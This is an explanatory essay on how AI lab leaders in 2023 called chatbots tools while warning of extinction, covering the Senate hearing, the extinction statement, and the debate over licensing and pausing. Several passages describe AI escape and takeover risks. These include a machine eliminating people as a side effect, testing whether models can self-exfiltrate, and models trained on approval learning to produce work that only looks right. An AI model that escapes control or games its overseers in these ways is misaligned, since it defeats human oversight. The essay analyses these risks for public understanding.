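# AI lab leaders in 2023: reassurances that chatbots are tools, AGI missions and extinction warnings

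## What AI lab leaders said in 2023

In 2023 three companies were building many of the strongest AI systems in public use. OpenAI, a San Francisco company whose chief executive was Sam Altman, made the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded in 2021, made the Claude models, and its chief executive was Dario Amodei. Google DeepMind, headed by Demis Hassabis, was Google's main AI research laboratory. Hassabis handed over its day-to-day management in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

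In 2023 the three men made public statements that many people found hard to reconcile. They presented chatbots as useful products, and Altman told the US Senate that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was "a tool, not a creature". They were also working towards machines that would match or surpass people at most mental work. In May all three signed a statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

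A chatbot like ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in late 2022, and within a few months it had 100 million monthly users. Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023) cited a study by the bank UBS that found TikTok had taken nine months to reach that number. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam but also made up facts with great confidence.

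### Tools, agents and AGI

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. Altman (2026) restated it in the same terms in *Our principles*. Broadly, AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter, which first set out the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In February 2023 the company used a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", which leaves out autonomy, so a system that sits idle between questions could in principle qualify.

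A tool, in this debate, is a system that acts only when a person directs it and stays under that person's control. A hammer is a tool in this sense, and so is a chatbot that does nothing until someone types. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. For example, a person asks for a working website, and the system decides what code to write, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Early agents already existed in the spring of 2023, including Auto-GPT, which programmers outside OpenAI had built on the company's models. It could use the internet and write source code.

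The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" fits poorly with the word "tool". A tool acts only when someone directs it, and it stays under its user's control. A system that does most paid work better than people do, without someone directing each step, lacks the first of these features. It might keep the second, since a manager can control employees who act on their own initiative and a pilot can switch off an autopilot. But engineers and institutions would have to secure that control, whereas a person using a hammer already has it.

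Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, though in 2023 OpenAI reserved the word for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes everyone's death. Many writers prefer "existential risk", which usually also includes catastrophes that some people would survive but from which humanity would never recover.

In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman described one way software could kill everyone. He argued that a machine pursuing some unrelated goal might take the resources we live on and wipe people out in the process, without malice, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands. The machine would not need to be conscious to do this. People might also use a capable model to design a pathogen. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, observed that researchers who feared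 such upheavals sometimes did not explain how they would come about.

### February to early May

OpenAI published the year's first major statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, on February 24. It acknowledged that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious. OpenAI hoped they were right, but said it would "operate as if these risks are existential". It also warned that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, could do "grievous harm to the world".

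In the essay, OpenAI also tied its products to its mission. It argued that a gradual transition to AGI was safer than a sudden one, and that releasing steadily stronger models would let people and governments adapt while the stakes were still fairly low. By this reasoning, ChatGPT was both a commercial product and a way to prepare for AGI.

Three weeks later, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Altman spoke to ABC News. Good Morning America reported that he did not share the science-fiction fear of models that make their own decisions and plot to take over the world. "It waits for someone to give it an input," he said, and he called the model "a tool that is very much in human control". He wanted users to think of ChatGPT as a co-pilot. He worried instead about people who might use such models for mass disinformation or cyberattacks, and about rival developers who might leave out the safety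 limits that OpenAI had put in. Yet he also said the public should be happy that OpenAI was "a little bit scared" of what it was making. He evidently saw no conflict between being scared of the model and calling it a tool under human control.

Also in March, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Roose reported that few people at the leading labs signed it.

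At a *Wall Street Journal* conference on May 2, Hassabis said he saw no reason for progress to slow, and said of AGI that "we could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away". Google had just merged its core AI research team with DeepMind under his leadership, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected the merger to help power the company's next products. According to *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* (Bove, 2023), Hassabis assured the audience that the AGI work would not endanger civilisation any time soon, because the company's current priority was to put AI into more products. He also asked for caution, with "very careful controlled experiments" to find out what the underlying systems do.

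That reassurance is odd, because a company's current focus on products is some evidence of what it will release next year but rather little evidence about the danger of a technology that its own head thinks is perhaps a few years away.

### The Senate hearing of May 16

Two weeks later Altman testified under oath before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opened by playing a recording that sounded like him. Voice-cloning software had generated the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. Altman sat beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a longtime critic of the methods behind chatbots.

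Before the famous exchange, two witnesses used the word "tool" within minutes of each other but reached different conclusions about what the law should cover. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, quotes Altman's opening statement, in which he said that OpenAI was working on tools that might one day help to cure cancer or address climate change, and that the benefits of those it had already released "vastly outweigh the risks". He also suggested government licences for models above a certain level of capability. Montgomery told the senators that "at its core, AI is just a tool", and argued that Congress should therefore regulate particular uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone.

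In the first round of questions, Senator Blumenthal quoted a line from the 2015 post in which Altman had called the creation of machines with superhuman intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, which was the senator's own biggest nightmare. He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

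The interpretation was wrong, because the 2015 post never discusses employment. In the sentence after the one Blumenthal read out, Altman wrote that an engineered virus was more certain to come than machine intelligence but less likely to "destroy every human in the universe".

Altman did not correct the senator, and his answer was about jobs. He expected a significant effect on them that was hard to predict, and he believed the jobs of the future would be far better. He said it was important to "think about GPT-4 as a tool, not a creature", and that it was easy to confuse the two. He also said that people had "a great deal of control" over how they used GPT-4 and that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, though he conceded that it would automate some jobs away entirely.

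Altman called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" when discussing its effect on jobs. He argued that a tool people use for particular tasks would make them more productive and mostly leave their jobs in place. The remark did not address the superhuman machines in the quotation he had just heard, so it was a poor answer to the senator, who had asked about his biggest nightmare.

When his turn came, Marcus spoke about labels for AI systems and about employment, where he expected AGI to replace a large share of human jobs, perhaps in 50 years. He then said that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is", and that he thought it was relevant to find out. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond.

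*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records Altman's reply. He first defended his optimism about work, while agreeing that "very powerful systems" would change the landscape. He then said his worst fear was that the field, the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He called this fear a big part of why he had come, and said, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He did not use the word "extinction", and nobody pressed him. Blumenthal said he hoped the rest of the industry would follow the example of OpenAI and IBM, and passed the questioning to Senator Josh Hawley.

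Later that day, reporters on Capitol Hill asked Altman how soon AI might become "self-aware" if Congress did nothing. He answered that people should "keep talking about this as a tool, not a creature", because the temptation to see a person in the machine was so strong (Colton and Murray, 2023, *Anti-'Terminator': AI not a 'creature' working toward self-awareness, OpenAI CEO Altman says*). He called the view of AI as a creature "the wrong frame". When asked for examples of scary AI, he named a system that could design new pathogens and one that could hack into computers.

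This remark is broader than Altman's testimony. He had spoken of GPT-4 under oath, but he spoke of "this" to the reporters when asked where AI was heading. The remark is also about how to talk about AI. Saying that a machine is not a creature denies that it has feelings, awareness and a will of its own. Someone can deny all of these and still fear the machine, as Altman's own example of the handwasher and the bacteria shows.

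### The extinction statement

On May 22, six days after the hearing, Altman published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They wrote of "the possibility of existential risk" from such systems, but judged the risks of existing ones to be about equal to those of other internet technologies.

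On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement gives no date, probability, mechanism or policy. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that it was deliberately brief. The organisers wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies, and they feared that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message.

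More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Many of their senior colleagues also signed, among them Sutskever and technology chief Mira Murati at OpenAI, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. So did Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer.

Many other signatories did not run AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, signed as university professors. Hinton had left Google that month to speak more freely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed, as did professors at Chinese universities, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, a member of Congress and a former UN disarmament chief.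 Any explanation of the statement based on how it benefited the companies also has to explain why these people signed.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta, one of the industry's largest companies, had signed.

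The 22-word sentence does not specify which AI it concerns, but the organisers' press release attributed the danger to "advanced, future AI systems". Hendrycks also distinguished "immediate" risks, such as misinformation and malicious use, from the possibility that later systems would threaten human existence, and he wanted action on both. The organisers also called it crucial to address the harm that AI was already doing. People who read only the sentence, or a headline about it, would not have seen these points.

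With the statement, the heads of three competing labs put their names to the same sentence about extinction for the first time. Hendrycks described it as a "coming-out" for industry figures who had previously voiced such worries only in private. That is not quite right for Altman, who had already written about them publicly in a 2015 blog post and his February 2023 essay.

### The rest of the year

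Amodei gave the fullest account of the three in written testimony to the same Senate subcommittee on July 25. Anthropic had launched Claude 2 for American users that month, and he told the senators that the company was proud of it. He then raised the question of why to develop the technology at all if he believed the risks were so severe. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, gave three answers. First, the benefits, in medicine and energy for instance, would be profound if people could manage the risks. Second, if the United States gave up the technology, it would hand the power to adversaries. Third, "the danger and the solution to the danger are often coupled", so a company had to work with the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe and to anticipate problems.

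Amodei described bias, false information and breaches of privacy and copyright as present dangers. Within two or three years, he expected AI to become good enough at science to help people cause large-scale destruction, above all through biology. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to test whether models could supply the difficult steps in making biological weapons, the ones a person cannot find through Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei thought a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them by 2025 or 2026.

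He placed loss of control last in his scheme. He wrote that at present "most AI systems are passive and merely converse with users", but that people might find them increasingly hard to control as they gained autonomy and the ability to act on the outside world. In the extreme case, this could threaten humanity as a whole. He admitted that this might sound like science fiction, but called it "at least potentially real" and reminded the senators that he had signed the statement in May. Even so, he asked them to concentrate on the nearer-term biological danger, because the longer-term risks were too abstract to make policy for directly.

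Amodei's phrase about passive systems resembles Altman's "waits for someone to give it an input", but Amodei used it in a sentence about how the passivity would end.

Hassabis took a similar line in October, in remarks to the *Guardian* quoted in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023). He said current systems "aren't of risk", but the next few generations might be, once they had "extra capabilities like planning and memory". Those two capabilities are much of what an agent needs. He said god-like AI was a long way off, though he could see the path there. He had already been urging caution in January, according to Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023).

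Altman returned to his comparison of tools and creatures on November 16, at a business summit in San Francisco, one day before OpenAI's board briefly ousted him. When people first talk to ChatGPT, he said, "it feels much more like a creature than a tool", and they see its limits only with use. He called current tools "not that powerful", but *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* (Mollman, 2023) also quotes him asking how to ensure that AI would be "a tool that has proper safeguards" as its power grew. In May he had described GPT-4 as a tool, whereas he now spoke of that status as something developers would have to work to preserve. He also said that telling people the technology would become "really powerful and really scary", and that they should regulate it later, was a "very difficult needle to thread".

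### Four readings

People have interpreted these statements in four main ways. The companies' own explanation is that the reassurances and the warnings are both true but apply to different systems. On this account, GPT-4 did wait for input, and the danger lay with successors that would plan, remember and act. Amodei and Hassabis came close to saying this explicitly, and Altman's testimony can be read the same way if it is taken to cover only the model he named. The weakness of this explanation is that someone has to be able to tell when a system has crossed from one kind to the other, preferably before it happens.

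Many safety researchers accept the warning about extinction and give little weight to the reassurance that chatbots are tools. They can grant that GPT-4 may have been controllable, but the companies were building it as a step towards something they thought might kill everyone. Calling the current model a tool describes only one stage of that programme. These researchers argue that if the warning is right, the companies should stop.

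The opposite view is that only the reassurance was true. People design AI systems, own them, and decide what to connect them to, and on this view greater capability will not change that. People who warn of extinction are then mistaking a powerful technology for a rival species, which is the confusion Altman warned the reporters against.

Other critics look at what the speakers stood to gain. The word "tool" is reassuring to customers and legislators who are considering a product. "Extinction" suggests that the product's makers command immense power, and it may lead to rules that only large companies can afford. This suspicion is compatible with each of the other views. A company can profit from saying something accurate, so proof that the labs had a motive would not settle whether the machines were dangerous.

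## The developers' defence: today's tools are not the systems they fear

The companies' own explanation was that they were reassuring people about one kind of system and warning them about another. OpenAI had already published this explanation eight days before the extinction statement, in a policy proposal that depended on both views.

### Two tiers of risk

In that proposal, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI distinguished existing AI systems from the more powerful ones it feared. It expected existing systems to create "tremendous value" and judged their risks "commensurate with other Internet technologies", so society's likely ways of handling them seemed adequate. The systems it feared would have "power beyond any technology yet created". It compared these with nuclear energy and synthetic biology, where governments cannot wait for an accident before writing the rules.

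OpenAI wanted different rules for systems above and below a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. Developers of systems above it would answer to an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict releases. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects could build models without licences or audits. OpenAI thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme enforceable.

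Its other argument was that applying similar standards to weaker systems would "water down the focus" on the dangerous ones. An inspector who had to license thousands of ordinary chatbots would have less time for a system that might do terrible harm. Critics pointed out that a threshold above every system then on sale also suited the companies selling them.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the May hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman whether "these tools you're creating" should be licensed, and he said yes. Senator Mazie Hirono later remarked that Congress did not need a licensing scheme just to make companies label AI-generated images. Altman agreed and said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI.

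He was more precise in written answers after the hearing, which AI Impacts (2023), a research group, included in a collection of the labs' policy statements. He supported licences for future models likely to be "more capable than models that have been previously shown to be safe". The threshold would therefore rise whenever a more capable model was shown to be safe, and only models stronger than that one would need a licence.

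### Prediction machines

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) also called current models "large-scale statistical prediction machines" and compared them to a much larger and more complex version of a phone's auto-complete.

Suppose someone types "The capital of France is" into a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The program splits the text into words and pieces of words and runs a long calculation on them, which gives every piece in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. "Paris" might get 90% and "a" might get 2%. The program picks a piece, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a special marker that ends the answer, even when the answer is a whole essay.

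The probabilities come from training. Developers feed the model passages from books and web pages and check what probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.1 if the model gave the right word a 90% probability, and about 4.6 if it gave only 1%. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the penalty slightly smaller. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a program that can summarise a report or write computer code.

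OpenAI then trained its models further on people's judgments of their answers. Altman described this feedback as the main way the company shaped GPT-4's behaviour after the initial training. He reported that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for content that OpenAI's rules prohibited. After this training, "prediction" is a slightly misleading word for what the model does. It still produces one piece of text after another, but developers have pushed it towards answers that people approve of, which may differ from the text that would come next on an average web page.

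All this seemed to support the word "tool", since few people worry that auto-complete has plans of its own. The model does nothing until a person types something. It then produces text and stops, and the person decides what to do with the text. Altman even put quotation marks around "understand" when he wrote that the models understand users' requests.

But next-word prediction is how a model produces text, and we can infer little from it about what the text can do. To predict the next line of a working computer program reliably, a model has to be good at programming. If another program runs the commands a model writes and feeds the results back as text, the model can act as an agent. Auto-GPT worked roughly like this, and Marcus told the senators that it frightened him.

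Altman's phrase "still human-directed" is less reassuring in context, because he used it to explain why OpenAI could not anticipate every use, abuse or failure of its models. The models are meant to follow instructions, and the company cannot know what people will ask for. The word "still" also leaves open the possibility that later systems will need less direction. In the answers that AI Impacts collected, Altman asked that any new liability rules recognise that AI systems "respond to human-driven commands", so that users would share responsibility for the results.

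### The argument in steps

OpenAI never set out its case as a formal argument, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. The AI systems of 2023 act on people's instructions, and developers and users can keep their risks to about the level of other internet technologies.
2. Later systems may be far more powerful and need much less direction, and nobody yet knows how to make the most powerful ones safe.
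3. The strictness of the rules for a system should match the danger it poses.
4. Developers and regulators can measure capability well enough to tell when a system is becoming dangerous.
5. It is therefore reasonable to reassure people about current systems, warn them about later ones, and apply strict rules from a capability threshold upwards.

The claim that present systems are controllable does not contradict the claim that future systems may not be, because they are about different systems. The claim about the future is also weaker, since it is only that control might fail. Someone who thought there was a one-in-twenty chance of losing control of a superintelligence could consistently call GPT-4 a harmless product and sign the extinction statement. That person would contradict themselves by also saying that AI of any kind would always stay under control. Altman's looser remark to reporters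 after the hearing came close to this.

The developers' position is comparable to that of someone who operates a university's research reactor. The operator can truthfully tell the neighbours that the reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, and can also campaign against nuclear weapons, even though both reactors and bombs work by splitting atoms. Senators also made nuclear comparisons at the hearing. When Peter Welch pointed out that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a licence, Altman called it "a great analogy".

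However, the comparison fails in an important way. Physicists can work out before a research reactor is built why it cannot explode like a bomb, but nobody can do the same calculation for a language model. Developers make the next model largely by using more data and computing power, along with better methods, and they learn much of what it can do by testing it afterwards. The reactor's operator also isn't trying to build a bomb, whereas OpenAI saw its products as steps towards AGI.

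Another difficulty is that "tool" describes who directs a system, while the threshold concerns how powerful it is. At the hearing, Altman suggested that a model able to help create "novel biological agents" should count as above the threshold. Such a model might do nothing until someone typed a question, which would make it a tool in the full sense, but it could still help a murderer cause a pandemic. Amodei's main warning to the senators in July was about this sort of misuse.

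The main protection against the worst misuse in 2023 was that models were not yet good enough to help much with it. OpenAI acknowledged this in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, writing that "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked. It added that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

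### Support from outside the companies

People outside the labs made similar distinctions. Marcus, who was not an ally of OpenAI, told the senators that they had barely discussed long-term risk. He did not think "that's where we are right now", but said they would need to worry about it as machines gained "a larger footprint on the world". He agreed with Altman that the greatest dangers lay ahead, but not that current systems were under control. He compared those systems to bulls in a china shop, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control".

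Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose district includes Silicon Valley, heard Altman make his point about tools and creatures at a dinner for members of Congress. He told CNN (2023) that Altman's most helpful contribution was "ramping down the hype".

The organisers of the extinction statement also faced the complaint that talk of future catastrophe would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. Hendrycks replied, in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, that it would be reckless either to prioritise only present harms or to ignore them, because societies can deal with several risks at once. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, he pointed out that few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19, and argued that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI.

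Two researchers who had volunteered to help write the statement and collect signatures developed this reply in August. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that present and future harms share some causes, including that developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. Their example was an American health system that wanted to allocate care according to need. Its algorithm used the cost of patients' past care as a stand-in for need. Because less money had historically been spent on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them, though nobody had intended it to.

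Another shared cause is the pressure to release or adopt systems before anyone has checked them properly. Brauner and Chan cited Microsoft's rushed Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users, and the Dutch tax authority, which used AI-generated risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. They thought the same two failings could lead to human extinction if they persisted in much more powerful systems. Independent audits and public oversight of computing power would help with both kinds of harm. They compared tackling both to climate policy, in which governments have to deal with today's disasters while trying to prevent worse ones.

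This is a good answer to the charge of distraction, but it does not fit easily with OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI wanted to spare systems below its threshold from burdensome audits, whereas Brauner and Chan wanted strong auditing partly because existing systems had already done serious damage. If Brauner and Chan are right about the causes, it was too generous to call present systems controllable. The discriminatory health algorithm ran as it was coded to, and people could have switched it off at any time, but it did not do what its designers wanted.

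The "yes/and" reply doesn't remove the need to choose, either. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) argued that present harms should come first because resources are limited. That is a fair point about legislators' time and research money, but a weaker argument against measures such as audits, which can catch both biased algorithms and dangerous new capabilities.

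Brauner and Chan also noted that most of the signatories were academics who did not work for industry. The security expert Bruce Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed without believing that AI could kill everyone. He thought AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had read the statement that way. The headlines about extinction surprised him.

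### What else has to be true

Even if the labs did not contradict themselves, they may not have been acting safely. A company can accurately describe a future danger and still bring it about. To avoid that, developers would have to recognise the threshold between today's tools and the systems they fear before they crossed it.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman how a law might define the threshold. Altman replied that the easiest way would be to set a limit on the computing power used to make a model. Regulators could check this before training began, but the limit would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do, which he thought would be harder but more accurate. However, a developer can test a model's abilities only after at least partly training it. Such tests can prevent a dangerous release, but they may come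 too late if the model is already dangerous inside the lab.

Altman gave Senator John Kennedy the example of testing whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. OpenAI had begun this kind of testing before it released GPT-4, when it arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to do a preliminary evaluation of the model's ability to perform certain autonomous actions.

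When Ossoff pressed for examples of capabilities that should require a licence, Altman mentioned biological agents, but he began with the ability to "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs". Taken literally, that test might already have covered models on the market, including his own. Earlier in the hearing, he had told Senator Josh Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Marcus had then cited research suggesting that opinionated language models could change their users' views. Altman had, however, asked to send Ossoff a considered answer later.

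OpenAI also did not expect a sudden break between ordinary AI and the dangerous kind. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". Regulators can draw a line on a continuum, but they need good measurements to decide where to put it. The licensing system that Altman asked Congress to build in May 2023 would depend on the scientific study of catastrophic risks. In December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* introduced a process for tracking and forecasting those risks, and admitted that the scientific study of them had "fallen far short of where we need to be".

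As AI systems improved, the methods for controlling them would also have to keep working or be replaced in time. Human feedback works well when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Most people can judge a thank-you letter, but few can find a subtle flaw in a huge computer program, and a model trained on their approval may learn to produce work that merely looks right. OpenAI expected to need new techniques for more powerful models, along with "tests to understand when our current techniques are failing". It planned to use AI to help people check the work of more complex models, and eventually to have AI suggest better techniques. This could work, but only if AI becomes capable enough to help in these ways before it becomes too capable for existing methods to control.

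In its May proposal, OpenAI called making a superintelligence safe "an open research question". This admission makes the warning more credible, since the company was trying to build one. It also means that the defence depends on the hope that researchers will find the answer before someone succeeds.

If they did not, a developer would have to be willing to stop. Hawley asked Altman whether he would pause development for six months, as the open letter in March had urged. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. But he objected to a fixed-length pause because he did not know what would happen when it ended. He preferred safety standards that models would have to meet, and said he expected there would be times when OpenAI found something it did not understand and needed to pause. His objection is sensible, because a company that stops after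 a model fails a test at least knows what it has to fix. However, this approach requires tests good enough to identify when a company should stop.

OpenAI had made some promises that might help. It called for public standards on when a developer should halt a training run, and its charter committed it to helping other projects with safety instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development. Altman told the senators that a non-profit controlled the company, that its profits were capped and that its directors had a duty to its mission. In principle, such a company could put safety ahead of its investors.

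Yet in the same May proposal, OpenAI argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", partly because the cost of building it fell every year and more groups were trying. OpenAI was writing about a permanent, worldwide halt, but a single developer considering a pause would face much the same problem. If its rivals were likely to carry on, it would lose its lead by stopping and might not prevent the danger. The pressure to continue would probably be strongest when several companies were close to the threshold, which is also when a pause would matter most.

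## The safety critics' case: if the warnings are true, the building should stop

Many people who shared the labs' fears objected to a plan to become careful later. They argued that a company that believes AI might kill everyone should not bring such AI closer, even if its current products are harmless.

### The oil company's promise

Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI to an oil company. Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has many readers in AI safety, was responding to the essay OpenAI had published in February. He imagined ExxonMobil issuing an excellent statement on climate change, saying that it has listened to the leading activists and will do everything they want once climate change "starts to be a real threat". An environmentalist might be delighted at first, but then wonder whether there is a single, easily noticed point at which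 climate change becomes a threat, whether that point is still in the future, and why the company plans to keep pumping oil until then.

Alexander argued that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", leaving researchers less time to learn how to control superintelligence. He was answering the objection that oil does damage with every barrel, whereas AI may do little until it reaches some dangerous level, so labs can keep building chatbots like those based on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that hurt no one. In 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus had put superintelligence at around 2043, about twenty years away. After OpenAI's advances the forecast moved to 2031, eight years away. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, but his argument needs only some acceleration. It also holds if the labs are right to distinguish today's tools from tomorrow's dangerous systems, because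 a perfectly safe product can still attract money and rivals that speed up work on the dangerous ones.

OpenAI's charter partly specified when the company would change course. It promised to help a safety-conscious rival instead of racing it, typically once the rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander called this a great start but asked who would judge the odds, define AGI, and choose which rivals deserved help. He wanted OpenAI to write down its triggers in advance so that nobody could change them later.

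In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed a more definite trigger. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause too. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. This improves on "later", though it relies on tests that catch the danger in time. *stop ai now*, an essay arguing for an immediate halt, borrows Yoshua Bengio's image of people racing into a bank of fog that may hide a cliff. Because they can't see the edge, they have to slow down well before they reach it.

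In September 2026 OpenAI's leaders spoke openly of AGI's arrival as they released GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI kept competing with Anthropic. The wording of OpenAI's charter does not settle whether the company should have stopped, which is roughly what Alexander had complained about.

### Calls to pause and to stop

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the labs did not quickly agree to one. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. Work on less powerful AI could continue.

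Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. More than 30,000 people added their names. No leading lab paused and no government ordered a moratorium. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month, and it released a chatbot in November. Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the institute, said six months later that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies. He said many of their leaders had told him privately that they wanted a pause, but none could pause alone.

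Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and had spent two decades working on how to make a superhuman machine safe. In an essay for *Time* a week after the letter, he wrote that the most likely result of building such a machine under anything like current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would track the chips, cap the computing power anyone could use, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

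A six-month pause makes little sense if Yudkowsky is right, since he thought the safety problem could take decades to solve. His MIRI colleagues later set out the reasoning at length in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They argued that AI progress will not level off at human ability, that superhuman systems are very likely to pursue goals, and that current methods are very likely to give them the wrong ones. Each step is open to dispute, and many signatories of the extinction statement would not go so far. Geoffrey Hinton, whom *The Problem* quotes, once suggested telling governments that AI had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within 20 years.

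But the case for stopping does not require Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI will kill everyone. No regulator would license a power station with a 10% or even a 1% chance of doing so just because its builders were sincere and its electricity would be cheap.

### What the word "tool" leaves out

Safety critics also have reason to object to the word "tool", even where it is accurate. Legislators who think of a chatbot as a tool will consider labels, liability and misuse by customers. If they know that its manufacturer is trying to build AGI, they may also ask whether it should be allowed to. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a late-2025 appeal for a ban on developing superintelligence, makes this distinction. It accepts that AI tools could bring great health and prosperity, but adds that "alongside tools" many leading companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence.

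Altman's answer to Senator Blumenthal about jobs and tools is a fair example of the problem, since he passed up a good opportunity to explain what OpenAI was aiming at. But the charge of lulling lawmakers is only partly justified, because he did not hide that aim from the same senators when he asked them to license future models.

By 2026 OpenAI's language had changed. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". Parekh (2026), writing in *AI*, considered it the year's most candid statement from a leading lab about what its builders think they are making.

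### Why the labs kept building

The labs have given several reasons for continuing, and the first is the good that AI could do. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Critics who count only the deaths AI might cause leave out the people who would die because of a delay.

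About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from its first day. By a rough calculation, a year's delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. This ignores the poverty and pain that AI might relieve, as well as everyone not yet born. So the benefits alone can't justify haste for someone who puts the risk at several per cent and thinks that extra time would reduce it appreciably. The main disagreement is about whether extra time would reduce the risk that much.

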